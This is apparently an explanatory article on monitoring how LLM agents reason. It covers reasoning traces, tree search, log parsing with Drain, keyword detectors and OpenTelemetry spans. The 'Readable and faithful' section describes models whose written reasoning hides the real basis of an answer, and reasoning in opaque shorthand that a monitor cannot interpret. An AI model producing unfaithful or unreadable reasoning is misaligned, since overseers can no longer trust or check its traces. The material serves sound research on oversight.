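# Observing how language model agents reason: chain-of-thought, tree-of-thought and Monte Carlo tree search

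## What is there to observe when a language model agent reasons?

A language model generates text piece by piece, and each new piece depends on all the text before it. A language model agent uses such a model to carry out a task. Ordinary software sends the model the task and a list of tools, such as a file search or a test runner. When the model writes tool calls, the software carries them out and sends back the results. This repeats until the model writes a final answer. Agents use this process to repair code, browse websites or look up facts.

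While working toward an answer, the model usually writes some prose about what it is doing and why. This prose, called its reasoning trace, is logged with the tool calls and error codes. Anyone who wants to know why an agent deleted a file or skipped a test will probably look there first. The trace will help them only if they can read it and it has much to do with what produced the action. These two conditions are easy to confuse.

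### The agent loop and its record

In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026) describes the loop in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent that runs on a programmer's own machine. The agent builds a prompt and queries the model. If the output contains a tool call, the agent executes it, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The turn ends when the model outputs a message to the user instead. A turn can include hundreds of tool calls. Each new prompt normally begins with an exact copy of the previous one, so the model's output at step 2 is still part of its input at step 20, unless the conversation has grown too long and Codex has replaced it with a shorter version.

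*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) introduced the practice of interleaving prose with tool calls. Besides acting on its environment, the agent could write a piece of text called a thought. A thought doesn't change the environment or return a result; it only adds to the context. If $c_t$ is the model's context at step $t$, and the model then writes a thought $\hat{a}_t$, the next context is $c_{t+1} = (c_t, \hat{a}_t)$. In the paper's examples, thoughts split a goal into parts, pick the useful line out of a search result, or revise a plan after something went wrong. *ReAct* also claimed that people could inspect these traces to understand the basis of the model's actions, which is a much stronger claim than that people could read them.

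For coding agents, Bouzenia and Pradel (2025), in *Understanding Software Engineering Agents*, define the record as a sequence of triples, $(t_1, a_1, r_1), (t_2, a_2, r_2), \dots$, where each triple holds a thought, an action and the result of that action. An invented example, in which an agent has to fix a calendar program that fails one of its tests, might run like this:

| Step | Thought | Action | Result |
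|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The test fails only for the year 1900. I should see how the program decides what counts as a leap year. | `search_code("is_leap")` | `calendar.py`, line 41: `return year % 4 == 0` |
| 2 | Line 41 leaves out the rule about centuries, so 1900 comes out as a leap year. I'll add the rule. | `edit_file("calendar.py", 41)` | exit code 0 |
| 3 | That should do it, but I'd better run the tests again. | `run_tests("calendar")` | 12 passed, exit code 0, 3.1 s |

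A program can easily check most of the right-hand side of this table, since tool names come from a fixed list and an exit code of 0 means success. But someone has to read the thoughts. If the tests had failed at step 3 and the model had then written that it had fixed the bug, every line would still be well formed, even though the thought contradicted the result. Bouzenia and Pradel call this a misinterpretation, and they looked for such mismatches by hand, labelling about 14,000 pairs of thoughts, actions and results.

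Real logs are less tidy than the table. One of the three agents in that study, AutoCodeRover, does not separate its reasoning cleanly from the rest of its output, so Bouzenia and Pradel wrote a heuristic that finds the tool names and takes the preceding text as the thought. In some of the ReAct experiments, the model decided when to write a thought, so some actions have no accompanying thought. In the sample record that Bolin prints, the reasoning entry consists of a short summary and a block of encrypted text.

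### Observability

The word "observability" comes from control theory, where Rudolf Kálmán introduced it for linear dynamic systems. A system is observable in this sense if someone can work out its current internal state from its outputs alone. Software engineers use the word more loosely. The *Observability primer* from OpenTelemetry, a widely used set of tools for instrumenting software, describes observability as the ability to ask questions about a system from outside, such as "Why is this happening?", without knowing its inner workings.

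To answer them, engineers have the software emit records, usually logs, metrics and traces. A log is a message with a timestamp; the primer's sample is a line from a web server that marks the start of a request for the home page. Metrics are numbers aggregated over a period, such as an error rate. A trace follows one request through all the services that handle it. It consists of spans, each recording one operation's name, timing and attributes, such as an HTTP status code. Every span except the first is nested under the operation that started it. This kind of trace is unrelated to a reasoning trace, which is prose.

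For the calendar repair, the scheme would give one root span for the whole run and seven spans beneath it, three for the tool calls and four for the model calls, the last of which produced the closing message to the user. A developer could see from these spans that the test run took 3.1 seconds and how many tokens (the pieces of text that models process) each model call used. However, timings and exit codes cannot show why the agent edited the program instead of the test, which could also have made the failure go away.

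Operational observability means tracking token counts, latency and the outcomes of calls, which is good for locating a failure in a run. *Watson* (Rombaut, Masoumzadeh and colleagues, 2024) proposed the term cognitive observability for knowing why the agent chose as it did.

*Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) makes a similar distinction in symbols, between computational state and reasoning provenance. The computational state at step $k$ is $S_k = (M_k, C_k, T_k)$, where $M_k$ is the messages so far, $C_k$ is the agent framework's own variables, and $T_k$ is the tool calls with their arguments and return values. The reasoning provenance is $R_k = (I_k, O_k, N_k, P_k)$, where the intent $I_k$ is why the agent chose the action, the observation $O_k$ is what it concluded from the result, the inference $N_k$ is how that conclusion changed its strategy, and $P_k$ is the version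 of the plan the step belonged to. For step 1 of the calendar repair, the intent would be to find the leap-year rule, the observation that the rule tests only for divisibility by four, and the inference that line 41 needs an edit. The record already contains all of this, since $M_k$ includes the text of every thought, but not in separate fields. The observation about step 1 appears in the thought of step 2, so somebody has to read both steps to assign it to step 1.

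### Three ways to make 24

The prose can also take different forms, depending on how the agent approaches a problem. A number puzzle used in *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) shows this well. The task is to make 24 from 4, 9, 10 and 13, using each number once and only basic arithmetic. One solution is 13 − 9 = 4, then 10 − 4 = 6, then 4 × 6 = 24.

In chain-of-thought (CoT) reasoning, the model writes the solution as one sequence. To make 24 from 4, 9, 10 and 13, it might write 13 − 9 = 4, note that 4, 4 and 10 are left, write 10 − 4 = 6, and finish with 4 × 6 = 24. Each step depends on the puzzle and on every step before it, so a bad first step can rule out a solution. If the model opens with 4 + 9 = 13, it has 10, 13 and 13 left, and no arithmetic on those makes 24. The log contains a single stretch of text, with nothing to mark where one thought stops and the next begins.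 Yao and colleagues point out that a thought in such a chain could be a phrase, a sentence or a paragraph.

In tree-of-thought (ToT) reasoning, a separate program called the controller decides what the model works on next. It gives the model the four numbers and asks for several possible first steps, such as 13 − 9 = 4, 10 − 4 = 6 and 4 + 9 = 13. An evaluator, which may be the same model under a different prompt, then rates the chance of reaching 24 from the numbers left after each step as sure, maybe or impossible. The controller drops 4 + 9 = 13 and asks for next steps from the other two. The solution then appears in two branches, because the model can subtract 9 from 13 either before or after subtracting 4 from 10. Each thought is clearly one equation, because the controller asked for one equation at a time.

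Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) has long been common in game-playing programs. It grows a tree by repeated trials and, as *Spatial State-Action Features for General Games* (2022) describes it, spends more effort on the parts that have looked promising so far. A language model can propose the steps, as in *Semantic Exploration with Adaptive Gating for Efficient Problem Solving with Language Models* (2025). On the puzzle, a first trial might start with 4 + 9 = 13 and continue to an end point with 10 + 13 − 13 = 10. This continuation is called a rollout. The result isn't 24, so the controller scores the trial 0. A second trial starts with 13 − 9 = 4 and ends at 4 + 4 + 10 = 18, which also scores 0. A third also starts with 13 − 9 = 4, but continues with 10 − 4 = 6 and reaches 24, which scores 1. The step 13 − 9 = 4 now has two visits and an average of 0.5, while 4 + 9 = 13 has one visit and an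 average of 0. On a puzzle, the search could stop there. On a task where success is less clear-cut, it would continue mostly through the step with the better average, but with some preference for steps it has seldom tried, in case an early failure was bad luck.

The steps can be actions as well as equations. *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2024) applies MCTS to agents that use tools, so each branch is a different action with a different result. In the calendar repair, one branch could edit line 41 and another could edit the test. To return to an earlier point, the controller pastes the earlier text into the prompt again. The files also have to be restored to their earlier state, and Zhou and colleagues keep to tasks where that is feasible.

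### Who keeps the tree

In ToT and MCTS as just described, the controller creates and tracks the branches. This is called external search. *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (2024) gives pseudocode for one such controller, which creates an empty child node for each possible move, connects the node to its parent and sets its visit count to zero. Each branch exists as data before the search tries it, so anyone with access to that data can list every option the search opened, without interpreting any prose.

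A model can also search with no controller at all. Reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer, do this routinely. *Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes how such a model typically reaches an initial answer, corrects itself and explores alternatives, all inside one block of text. On the puzzle this might read:

> 4 + 9 is 13, so I have 10, 13 and 13. 10 + 13 is 23, so close, but there's still a 13 to use up. OK, go back. 13 − 9 is 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10...

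This is in-text search. A reader can draw a tree from the passage, but no software made a node for 4 + 9 = 13 or recorded when the model abandoned it, so researchers who want the tree have to extract it from the text. *ReasoningLens* (2026) cuts the text into small planning units and links them by relations such as backtracking. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) parses traces into graphs, and *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (2026) does something similar to capture branches that split, merge or return to an earlier point. In each case the tree is an analyst's interpretation of the text, so it can contain kinds of errors that a controller's own list of nodes cannot.

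The two kinds of search also give the model different input. A node in ToT holds the puzzle and the thoughts on the path to that node, so when the model extends 13 − 9 = 4, its input does not include the failed 4 + 9 = 13. In the passage above, the failed attempt stays in the context even after the model writes "go back", and it can influence everything that follows. A controller can combine both kinds of search by calling a reasoning model, in which case any node of the external tree may contain its own in-text search.

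### Readable and faithful

A record is readable if a monitor (a person or program that checks an agent's records for errors or misbehaviour) can understand it. Written reasoning is faithful to the extent that it reflects the computation that produced the answer or action. Reasoning can be readable without being faithful, and vice versa.

Suppose that the prompt for the puzzle happens to contain, in some notes further up, the line (13 − 9) × (10 − 4). The model takes its answer from the notes. It then writes 13 − 9 = 4, 10 − 4 = 6, 4 × 6 = 24 and does not mention them. Anyone can read this trace, and the arithmetic is right, but it is not how the model came by the answer. (Something close to this has happened in experiments that Rombaut and colleagues cite, where a cue in the prompt changed models' answers and their explanations left it out.)

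A model whose training rewarded very short traces might write only "d9 k4 q" before it answers. Researchers might then find by experiment that "d9" means subtracting 9 from the largest number, and that replacing it with "d4" changes the answer as subtracting 4 would. The model is using these marks to compute its answer, but a monitor that doesn't know what they mean can't tell from them how the model is reasoning.

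The tidy trace would be the same, word for word, if the model had really worked the puzzle out, so even a careful reader can't tell the two cases apart from the trace alone. Someone has to delete the notes, alter a step in the trace, or make some other change, then run the model again and see whether the answer changes.

*How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) concludes from a theoretical analysis that reasoning traces do not have to be understandable to people, since the same gains in accuracy are available whenever the model's next-token predictions have a tree-like structure. This result concerns whether a trace helps the model, which is not quite the same as whether the trace is faithful, but it weakens the hope that models will keep writing plain prose because plain prose works best.

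A trace may be faithful even when its reasoning is wrong. In the ReAct experiments, Yao and colleagues read 50 chain-of-thought traces that had ended in correct answers to questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions each need facts from two or more Wikipedia passages. They found made-up reasoning or facts in 14% of them. The figure was 6% for ReAct traces, where the model could consult Wikipedia. If the model did rely on an invented date, a trace that includes the date accurately records the mistake, and is more useful to a monitor than a flawless derivation that had no part in the answer.

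## Why can a log parser not read a chain of thought?

A log parser is a program that turns the free text of log messages into structured records, so that other software can count and compare them. Engineers use parsers on logs that are far too long for anyone to read. *Drain* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2017) mentions large services that write 50 GB of logs an hour, or roughly 120 to 200 million lines. An agent's thoughts also end up in its logs, so an engineer might well try running the same parser over them. It would run without errors, but the templates it returned would be close to useless, because an agent's thoughts are not produced the way ordinary log messages are.

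### How Drain parses a log message

Log messages come from logging statements that programmers write into the source code. In the Hadoop Distributed File System (HDFS), which stores large files as blocks spread over many machines, one of them might look roughly like this:

`log("Received block " + id + " of size " + size + " from " + address)`

Whenever a program reaches a logging statement, it prints the same fixed words with new values in the gaps. *System Log Parsing* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2022) defines an event type as the group of log entries that come from one such statement. The event type's template keeps the fixed words and puts placeholders where the values go. A parser usually has no access to the source code, so it has to work out the templates from the printed lines. This is feasible because there are so few templates. One HDFS log used by He and colleagues has 11,175,629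 messages and 29 event types.

Drain is a widely used parser that handles messages one at a time, as they arrive. Take this line from the HDFS log, without its timestamp:

`Received block blk_3587508140051953248 of size 67108864 from /10.251.42.84`

Suppose that Drain has already processed one similar line, with a different block, a different address and a size of 3549. It then goes through five steps:

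1. Drain masks the obvious variables, using a few simple patterns that the user supplies. For HDFS these match block IDs and IP addresses. With a constant in place of each match, the line becomes `Received block BLK of size 67108864 from IP`.
2. It counts the tokens, which for Drain are just the pieces between spaces. There are eight, so it looks only at groups of eight-token messages.
3. It follows the leading tokens. He and colleagues used one leading token for HDFS, so Drain goes to the groups that start with "Received". (A token with a digit in it would go to a catch-all branch.)
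4. It compares the line with the template of each group it finds there. The similarity is the share of positions where the tokens are identical, $\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} [a_i = b_i]$, where $n$ is the number of tokens and the bracket is 1 if token $a_i$ of the message equals token $b_i$ of the template, and 0 otherwise. Only the size differs here, so the similarity is 7/8, or 0.875. The threshold for HDFS was 0.5.
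5. The line joins the group, and Drain replaces the token that differs with a placeholder. The template is now `Received block BLK of size * from IP`. If no group had reached the threshold, Drain would have started a new one, with the message itself as the template.

Other programs then work with the event types instead of the text. He et al. counted how often each of the 29 events occurred in each of 575,061 blocks, and used a statistical method to flag blocks with unusual counts. With Drain's templates, the method found 10,720 of 16,838 true anomalies and raised 278 false alarms. With perfect templates, it would have found 11,195 and raised the same number of false alarms. With templates from SHISO, an older parser with an accuracy of 0.93 compared to Drain's 0.99, it raised 1,907 false alarms. Putting a few lines in the wrong group can therefore make anomaly detection much less reliable.

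### Three thoughts about an appointment

Suppose an agent is moving a patient's appointment to another day, and its log contains these three (invented) thoughts. The table shows how Drain handles them under the default settings of logpai's *Drain3*, the maintained version of the program. Those defaults are two leading tokens and a threshold of 0.4.

| Thought | Tokens | Branch | Resulting template |
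|---|---|---|---|
| I will now cancel the old slot | 7 | "I will" | `I will <*> cancel the old slot` |
| I will not cancel the old slot | 7 | "I will" | `I will <*> cancel the old slot` |
| The original booking can go now | 6 | "The original" | `The original booking can go now` |

The sentences with "now" and "not" state opposite decisions, but Drain merges them because they match in six of seven positions, a similarity of 0.86. "The original booking can go now" states the same decision as the first, but Drain never compares it with either of them because it has only six tokens.

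Software that counts event types would count "I will now cancel" and "I will not cancel" as two occurrences of one event. The parser treats "now" and "not" as values that fill a placeholder, like the user's name in `user <*> logged in`, one of logpai's examples. The word "not" is still in the output, since Drain3 can list the values that filled each placeholder.

Changing the settings doesn't help much. Branching on three leading tokens would separate "now" from "not", but it would also separate "now" from "definitely", and a negation later in the sentence would still be replaced by a placeholder. A threshold of 0.9 would also separate the pair, but it would separate the two HDFS lines as well, and those belong together.

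*A Directed Acyclic Graph Approach to Online Log Parsing* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) describes a later version of Drain that sets a separate similarity threshold for each group. The threshold starts at half the share of tokens without digits, which is 0.5 for these sentences, so the "now" and "not" sentences still merge. It then rises to 1, but this version measures similarity only over the fixed words. "I will never cancel the old slot" matches all six, so it joins the group too. This version can also merge templates of different lengths if they share enough words in the same order. "I will now cancel the old slot" and "The original booking can go now" share only one word, which gives a similarity of 1/6. He and colleagues needed this option on only one dataset, where they set the threshold at 0.95.

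Drain makes the same kind of mistake on real logs. Le and Zhang (2021), in *Log-based Anomaly Detection Without Log Parsing*, found it in the log of a BlueGene/L supercomputer, where "machine check enable" is normal and "machine check interrupt" is a fault. Drain turned both into `machine check *`, a template that covered 6,594 messages. Le and Zhang could repair such errors by matching each bad line to the nearest entry in a list of correct templates for that log, but nobody has such a list for an agent's thoughts.

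### The assumptions behind a template

Drain depends on a program having a limited number of logging statements, each of which prints many lines. Developers of a large system may add hundreds of statements a month, but each new one soon produces repeated lines. In the BlueGene/L log, a single event type, `generating *`, accounted for 36% of all lines. A model's thoughts, by contrast, all pass through one statement in the agent's software, something like `log("thought: " + text)`, which fixes only the prefix. By Zhang and colleagues' definition, the correct template for every thought is therefore `thought: *`. A perfect parser would return that template each time and leave all the useful information in the placeholder.

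Drain also assumes that fixed words identify an event. This holds for HDFS logs because a programmer wrote "Received block" into the code, so the program prints the same words each time. A model's wording can change from one mention to the next, so the same appointment can appear as "the old slot", "the original booking" or "the 10:30".

Log parsers also assume that each message reports one event. A model may make several decisions in a single thought or take a paragraph to reach one, so somebody has to split the text into units before parsing it. *ReflCtrl* (2025), a method for controlling how much a model reflects, splits reasoning traces at blank lines, which reasoning models use fairly consistently. *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (2025) instead treats each stretch of reasoning with its own intermediate answer as a unit. The two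 rules can split the same trace in different places, and neither guarantees that a unit contains only one decision.

Finally, a log message normally asserts that something happened. The programmer put the "Received block" statement after the code that receives the block, so the line is decent evidence that a block arrived. Thoughts are often not assertions at all:

- "If they have nothing on Tuesday, I could cancel the old slot anyway." (a supposition)
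- "The user said not to cancel the old slot until the new one is confirmed." (a report of someone else's words)
- "So I cancel the old slot. No, too early." (a retraction)

A program could correctly find "cancel" and "old slot" in all of these and still be wrong to record a cancellation. Better synonym matching doesn't solve this. Le and Zhang avoided parsing errors by skipping the parser and converting each whole message into a vector that represents its meaning, and their detector scored above 0.95 out of 1 on four public log datasets. The vector for "The original booking can go now" might well be close to the one for "I will now cancel the old slot", but so might the vector for the supposition. The lines in those datasets report what a machine did, so the scores don't show whether the method can tell a supposition from a report.

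### Failures in which every call succeeds

A parser can read an agent's tool calls, but monitoring those calls without the chain of thought can miss the agent's mistakes. *Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. In one, a patient asks a scheduling agent to move an appointment but to keep the original until a new slot is confirmed. The agent cancels the original first and then finds no new slot. Every call can still return a success code, so a conventional check of the log finds nothing unusual. In the other, an agent handling expense claims reads a receipt, classifies the expense, checks the policy and submits the reimbursement, all in the right order and without raising an error. But it has classified a sightseeing tour as a conference activity, and the company pays for it.

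In the appointment case, the check that failed looked for error codes. A different check on the same log would have caught the agent's mistake, so the case is weaker evidence against parsing than it seems. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) describes a system with formal rules about the order of tool calls. One kind of rule, called Before, requires that another call has already taken place, and it can refer to that call's output. A rule requiring a successful confirmation of a new slot before every cancellation would catch the mistake without anyone reading the agent's reasoning.

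The rule would have to act before the cancellation goes through. Wang and colleagues ran 96 trials on simulated tasks and planted a fault, such as an update to the wrong order, in 72 of them. When a repair step ran only after the agent had finished, the final result was correct in 99% of trials, but the share of trials free of unsafe operations stayed at 50% because the repair could not undo what had already happened. The rule would also have to apply only to cancellations that are part of a move, or it would block patients who just want to cancel. Identifying those cancellations requires interpreting the patient's request, which is in prose.

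Ordering rules can't catch the sightseeing tour, because the agent made its calls in the right order. The same system also has rules that test the inputs of a call, so one could require every submitted expense to belong to an approved category. The tour would presumably still pass, because the agent labeled it "conference activity", which is likely an approved category. The mistake was choosing that label, and if the agent wrote down a reason for it, the reason is in its thoughts.

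A deterministic parser can still read much of an agent's record. Many reasoning models put delimiters around their reasoning, so a program can separate it from the final answer without understanding either. The tool calls, token counts and timings in the agent's spans are enough to detect when it calls the same tool forty times in a row or spends ten times its usual number of tokens on a simple request. A monitor can use these signs to decide where to look in the prose.

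### Keywords

The nearest deterministic substitute for reading a chain of thought is searching it for telltale words. Researchers often do this, mostly to find places where a model reconsiders. *ReflCtrl*, for instance, labels a piece of text as reflection if it contains a phrase such as "Wait" or "Let me check". The method takes almost no compute, and it is easy to see why a passage matched.

The measured error rate of keyword matching varies with the study and its method. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) used a pattern that included "wait", "mistake", "revisit" and "recalculat". A manual check of 100 randomly chosen matches put its precision at 94%, and the false matches were mostly harmless phrases such as "let me rewrite". The check covered only passages that matched, so it doesn't measure how many self-corrections the pattern missed. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like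 Training* (2025) reports worse results, with "wait" and "try again" frequently producing false positives. The researchers cut their list to a few strongly indicative terms, but this risked missing reflection that was worded differently. They also had a language model, GPT-4o-mini, classify the responses. It removed many false positives and found some implicit cases, but still made mistakes, particularly on long and complicated responses.

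*Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (2025) compared how a keyword list and three language models sorted reasoning steps into reflection, backtracking and other. Every pair of methods agreed on more than 85% of steps. This is encouraging, but if most steps were "other", two methods could agree that often and still disagree about many of the reflection and backtracking steps.

The lists also differ from one another. *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors* puts "wait" under reflection and "alternatively" under backtracking. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) counts "wait" as a reversal and "alternatively" as branching. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026), which traces where reasoning models got the word "wait", compares several earlier lists, including one with five patterns and another with 35 markers. The developers of DeepSeek-R1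 counted ten words, including "but" and "however", which appear in most English prose of any length. Another published list omits "wait".

This matters because "wait" made up 87% of the reversal matches in the chemistry study, so the researchers also computed every rate without it. They had not checked their list against hand labels, and they used the counts only to compare conditions, which seems to be as far as the counts can be trusted.

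Even a correct keyword match can be ambiguous. *Oops, Wait* (2026) tracked the probability of the model's answer through a trace and found that many instances of "wait" appear near a sudden jump in that probability. Before the jump, the word tends to introduce a new idea or a change of course, while after it the model has usually settled on its answer and is only double-checking. The paper used the probabilities to distinguish these cases, but a parser that searches the text for keywords doesn't have them.

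In the appointment example, a keyword search would mislead. It would flag "I'll wait for the clinic to confirm before I cancel anything" because of the word "wait", although the model isn't reconsidering anything and is about to do the right thing. It would also miss "I will now cancel the old slot", which contains no keyword from any of these lists.

### Three things called non-determinism

People often explain this by saying that language models are non-deterministic, while log parsers need deterministic software. "Non-deterministic" can mean at least three things here, and they cause different problems.

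A log parser would have trouble with a chain of thought even without sampling. A model usually picks each token at random, according to the probabilities it has computed, so the same prompt can produce different text on different runs. This randomness alone doesn't stop a parser. If a program rolled dice and logged `rolled 4` and `rolled 2`, Drain would reduce its log to `rolled *`. With sampling switched off, the model would always pick the most likely token, and a given prompt would produce the same thought every time, at least in principle. But the next patient's request would still produce a sentence that was new to the parser.

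Drain fails on chains of thought because their wording varies. It would fail even if the model always gave the same output for the same input, or if a person had written the thoughts.

The remaining kind arises when somebody uses a second language model to read the log. This is a popular idea. Ma, Yang and Chen (2026), in *LLM4Log*, reviewed 145 papers that apply language models to logs, and log parsing and anomaly detection made up about two-thirds of the work. The attraction is that such models can cope with varied wording. In the trials that Wang and colleagues ran, a language model read the agent's messages together with its tool calls, their results and snapshots of the system's state. It flagged all 72 runs with a planted fault and none of the 24 clean ones. (Every setting recorded the same data, so the trials don't show how much of this success came from the prose.)

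A language model used as the reader may give different results from run to run, even on the same text. A survey, *LLM-based event log analysis techniques* (2025), describes a test of six models as log parsers in which GPT-3.5 varied least across repeated prompts and Zephyr, a small open model, varied a lot. Those models are now old, but *Parser-Free Querying of Security Logs* (2026) has more recent figures from language models that answered queries about three small sets of logs. Each evaluation ran five times with everything else held fixed. Most queries got exactly the same score every time, but about 5% swung between 0 (a complete failure) and 1 (a perfect answer). An average over all the queries would hide these swings, which matter to someone who needs one particular answer, such as whether a file was deleted.

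Shetaia and Kauffman (2026) point out in *DeepParse* that this variation makes parsing hard to audit. To avoid this problem, their system shows a language model about 50 lines of a log just once and has it write patterns for the variable parts. Drain then applies those patterns to the whole log without a language model, so identical lines always get identical templates. On 16 log datasets, the system recovered the exact template for 97.6% of lines on average and ran nearly 100 times faster than a language model that reads every line.

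Applied to thoughts, this approach would still give repeatable results, but it would put "The original booking can go now" in the same wrong group every time. Fifty lines are a good sample of a log because the remaining millions come from the same few logging statements, whereas fifty thoughts reveal little about how the model will phrase the next one. Shetaia and Kauffman could compute the 97.6% figure because each log line has a correct template to compare with. Thoughts have no such template, so before anyone can score a program that reads them, somebody has to decide what it should extract from a sentence like "If they have nothing on Tuesday, I could cancel the old slot anyway."

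## What do tracing tools and model interfaces record of the reasoning?

A program can interpret a thought only if the thought is in the log, and often it isn't. In the second model call of the calendar repair, for example, the agent decided to add the missing rule to line 41. The text of that decision must pass through the provider's interface, the library that turns the call into a span, the software that forwards and stores the span, and the screen on which a developer views it. The text can be lost at any of these points, usually without an error message.

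### What the provider sends back

The company that runs a model has all of its written reasoning, because the model generates that text token by token. Customers may get the full text, a summary, an encrypted block or just a count of the tokens. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines can also keep all of this text.

The sample record from OpenAI's Codex, with its short summary and encrypted block, is near the restrictive end of this range. The agent can send the block back with its next prompt so the model can keep using its earlier reasoning, but the developer can't read the block, even though it is stored on their machine. The developer can read the summary but can't tell what it leaves out. For example, "Correcting the leap-year check" would be an accurate summary of the calendar repair even if the model had spent most of its reasoning on whether to edit the test instead.

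A provider can also run several chains of thought in parallel and return one answer, so the customer sees only one request and one response. If the reasoning in seven of eight chains supported editing the test and the provider's software picked the eighth, the customer might not be able to tell from the response.

### What OpenTelemetry's conventions cover

OpenTelemetry publishes semantic conventions, which are agreed names for the fields on a span. If every library records the number of generated tokens as `gen_ai.usage.output_tokens`, a dashboard can add up their counts. The *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* define one type of span for model calls and another for tool executions. The *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* add types for creating and invoking an agent.

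For the second step of the calendar repair, a library that followed these conventions would produce one span covering the whole run and two beneath it.

| Span | Normally recorded | Recorded only if the developer opts in |
|---|---|---|
| `invoke_agent` | the agent's name, the provider, the model, timing | instructions and messages |
| `chat` | the provider, the model, token counts, the reason the output ended, timing | instructions, the chat history sent to the model, the model's output |
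| `execute_tool edit_file` | the tool's name, the ID of the call, any error type, timing | the arguments and the result |

A developer who hadn't opted in would learn that the agent ran `edit_file` without an error, but not which file it edited. The default record therefore lacks tool arguments and results as well as the prose. In the appointment example, a rule about the order of calls could have caught the early cancellation only with access to what the search for a new slot had returned, and a monitor working from these spans alone would not have that result.

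In OpenTelemetry's conventions, a model's message consists of parts, such as text or a tool call. The Python library includes a part called `Reasoning` for "reasoning/thinking content received from the model". This part can only hold what the provider has sent, and libraries leave it out by default along with the rest of the message content. A separate field records how many output tokens were used for reasoning. It was added in version 1.41, according to *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools*, a guide by the database company Greptime. A developer can compare this count with the length of a summary to estimate how much is missing, which would be a lot for a 50-token summary of 2,000 reasoning tokens.

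Greptime also claims that the agent spans make an agent's reasoning visible. Its own example lists model calls and tool calls in order, with comments such as "Model decides to search", which Greptime's writers added for the reader. Boyu Wang (2026) makes a more careful claim in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, a post for a company that sells tracing software. Wang says these spans can let someone reconstruct the path of execution, but they do not expose the model's private reasoning.

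OpenTelemetry's conventions for recording model calls are still changing. They moved to their own repository in June 2026, and as of August 21 it was still marked "Development" and had no official release, as Boyu Wang notes. Older libraries are supposed to keep emitting the format of version 1.36 or earlier unless the developer sets an environment variable. Two applications can therefore both follow OpenTelemetry's guidance and still record the same model call in different fields.

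### Branches, scores and dropped options

OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, the list of attributes that the project has since moved, has fields for parts of a tree search. Suppose a controller is searching for a way to make 24 from 4, 9, 10 and 13. If it requests three candidate steps as separate completions, it can record the number of steps in `gen_ai.request.choice.count`, and the span can hold one output message for each. When the evaluator rates 4 + 9 = 13 as impossible, the rating can go into an evaluation label, with a numerical score and a written explanation.

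But the list has no field for a branch, for which earlier thought a new one extends, or for the controller's decision to drop an option. The evaluation fields can hold the evaluator's opinion of 4 + 9 = 13, such as "impossible", but they don't show whether the controller acted on it. A controller that always keeps the best two options may keep one with a poor rating.

The nesting of spans looks like a substitute, because spans already form a tree. That tree shows which operation started which. If one loop in the controller makes all the model calls, their spans are siblings under the same parent, however deep the search went. The developers could nest them by branch instead or add fields of their own, though other tools wouldn't know what the fields meant. (What a tree search ought to log is a matter for the section on tree-of-thought.)

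### From the span to the screen

A span that is recorded correctly can still be altered before a developer sees it. Groves (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI in the wild*, lists four places where the data can go wrong: the application, a processor that converts spans on export, the storage system's intake, and the user interface. He found that some tools replace the standard field names with their own, which only compatible software can use. Spring AI, a framework for Java programs, used the right names but sent every value as text, including the token counts. OpenLIT, a library he rated highly, used the wrong name for reasoning tokens. A mismatch like this can make a dashboard show zero reasoning tokens without reporting an error, and a developer might conclude that the model did no reasoning.

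Groves calls the ranking personal, and he works for Datadog, which competes with some of the tools he ranks. He gave the talk in May 2026, so some of these faults may have been fixed since. His advice to look at the raw spans is still sensible, because a tool that claims to support the standard may not keep every field.

In *Guidance Needed on Reasoning Models Integration for Phoenix*, a question on a support forum, a user had put reasoning text from the provider in a custom field of the output message. Phoenix, a tracing tool, stored the field but did not display it with the formatted messages, so the reasoning was visible only in the raw data.

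### Finding the reasoning without reading it

*AgentTrace* (AlSayyad, Huang and Pal, 2026) describes a Python package designed to collect more of this automatically. It sorts records into three "surfaces". The operational surface contains the agent's method calls, with their timing and results. The cognitive surface contains prompts, completions and any reasoning the package can extract from them. The contextual surface contains the agent's interactions with databases, files and web services. Shared trace IDs connect the records, so a developer can go from a piece of recorded reasoning to the database query that followed it.

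AgentTrace wraps the agent's methods. Suppose the calendar agent has a method that queries the model for its next step. AgentTrace replaces this method with a wrapper that logs a start event, runs the original method and checks the completion for marked-off reasoning. The wrapper looks for known markers, XML tags, and JSON fields with names such as `plan` or `reflection`. If it finds any reasoning, it logs the text as a cognitive event. It then logs that the method has finished and returns the cleaned answer to the agent.

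AgentTrace uses tags to locate reasoning but does not interpret it. It would record "I will now cancel the old slot" and "I will not cancel the old slot" as cognitive events with the same fields and different text. If the model wrote its plan outside any tags, the wrapper would pass the completion through and extract nothing. AgentTrace is therefore most useful for supplying text to another program that can interpret it.

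AlSayyad and colleagues also call the method non-intrusive, which seems doubtful for some agents. In a ReAct agent, each thought is part of the model's next prompt. If the wrapper strips the thought from the completion before the agent's own code sees it, the next prompt will lack it, and the logging may change how the model acts. The paper reports no experiment that would settle this, no test of whether the records help anyone detect an attack or a mistake, and no measurements to support its claim of low overhead.

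According to AlSayyad and colleagues' summary, *AgentOps* (2024), by Dong, Lu and Zhu, instead divides the record into separate types of span for reasoning, planning, workflows, tasks, tools and model calls. A developer could then search a week of runs for planning spans instead of opening every model call. This works well if the agent's software has a distinct planning step. If the model plans, reasons and picks a tool in one paragraph, somebody has to read the paragraph to decide where the planning ends.

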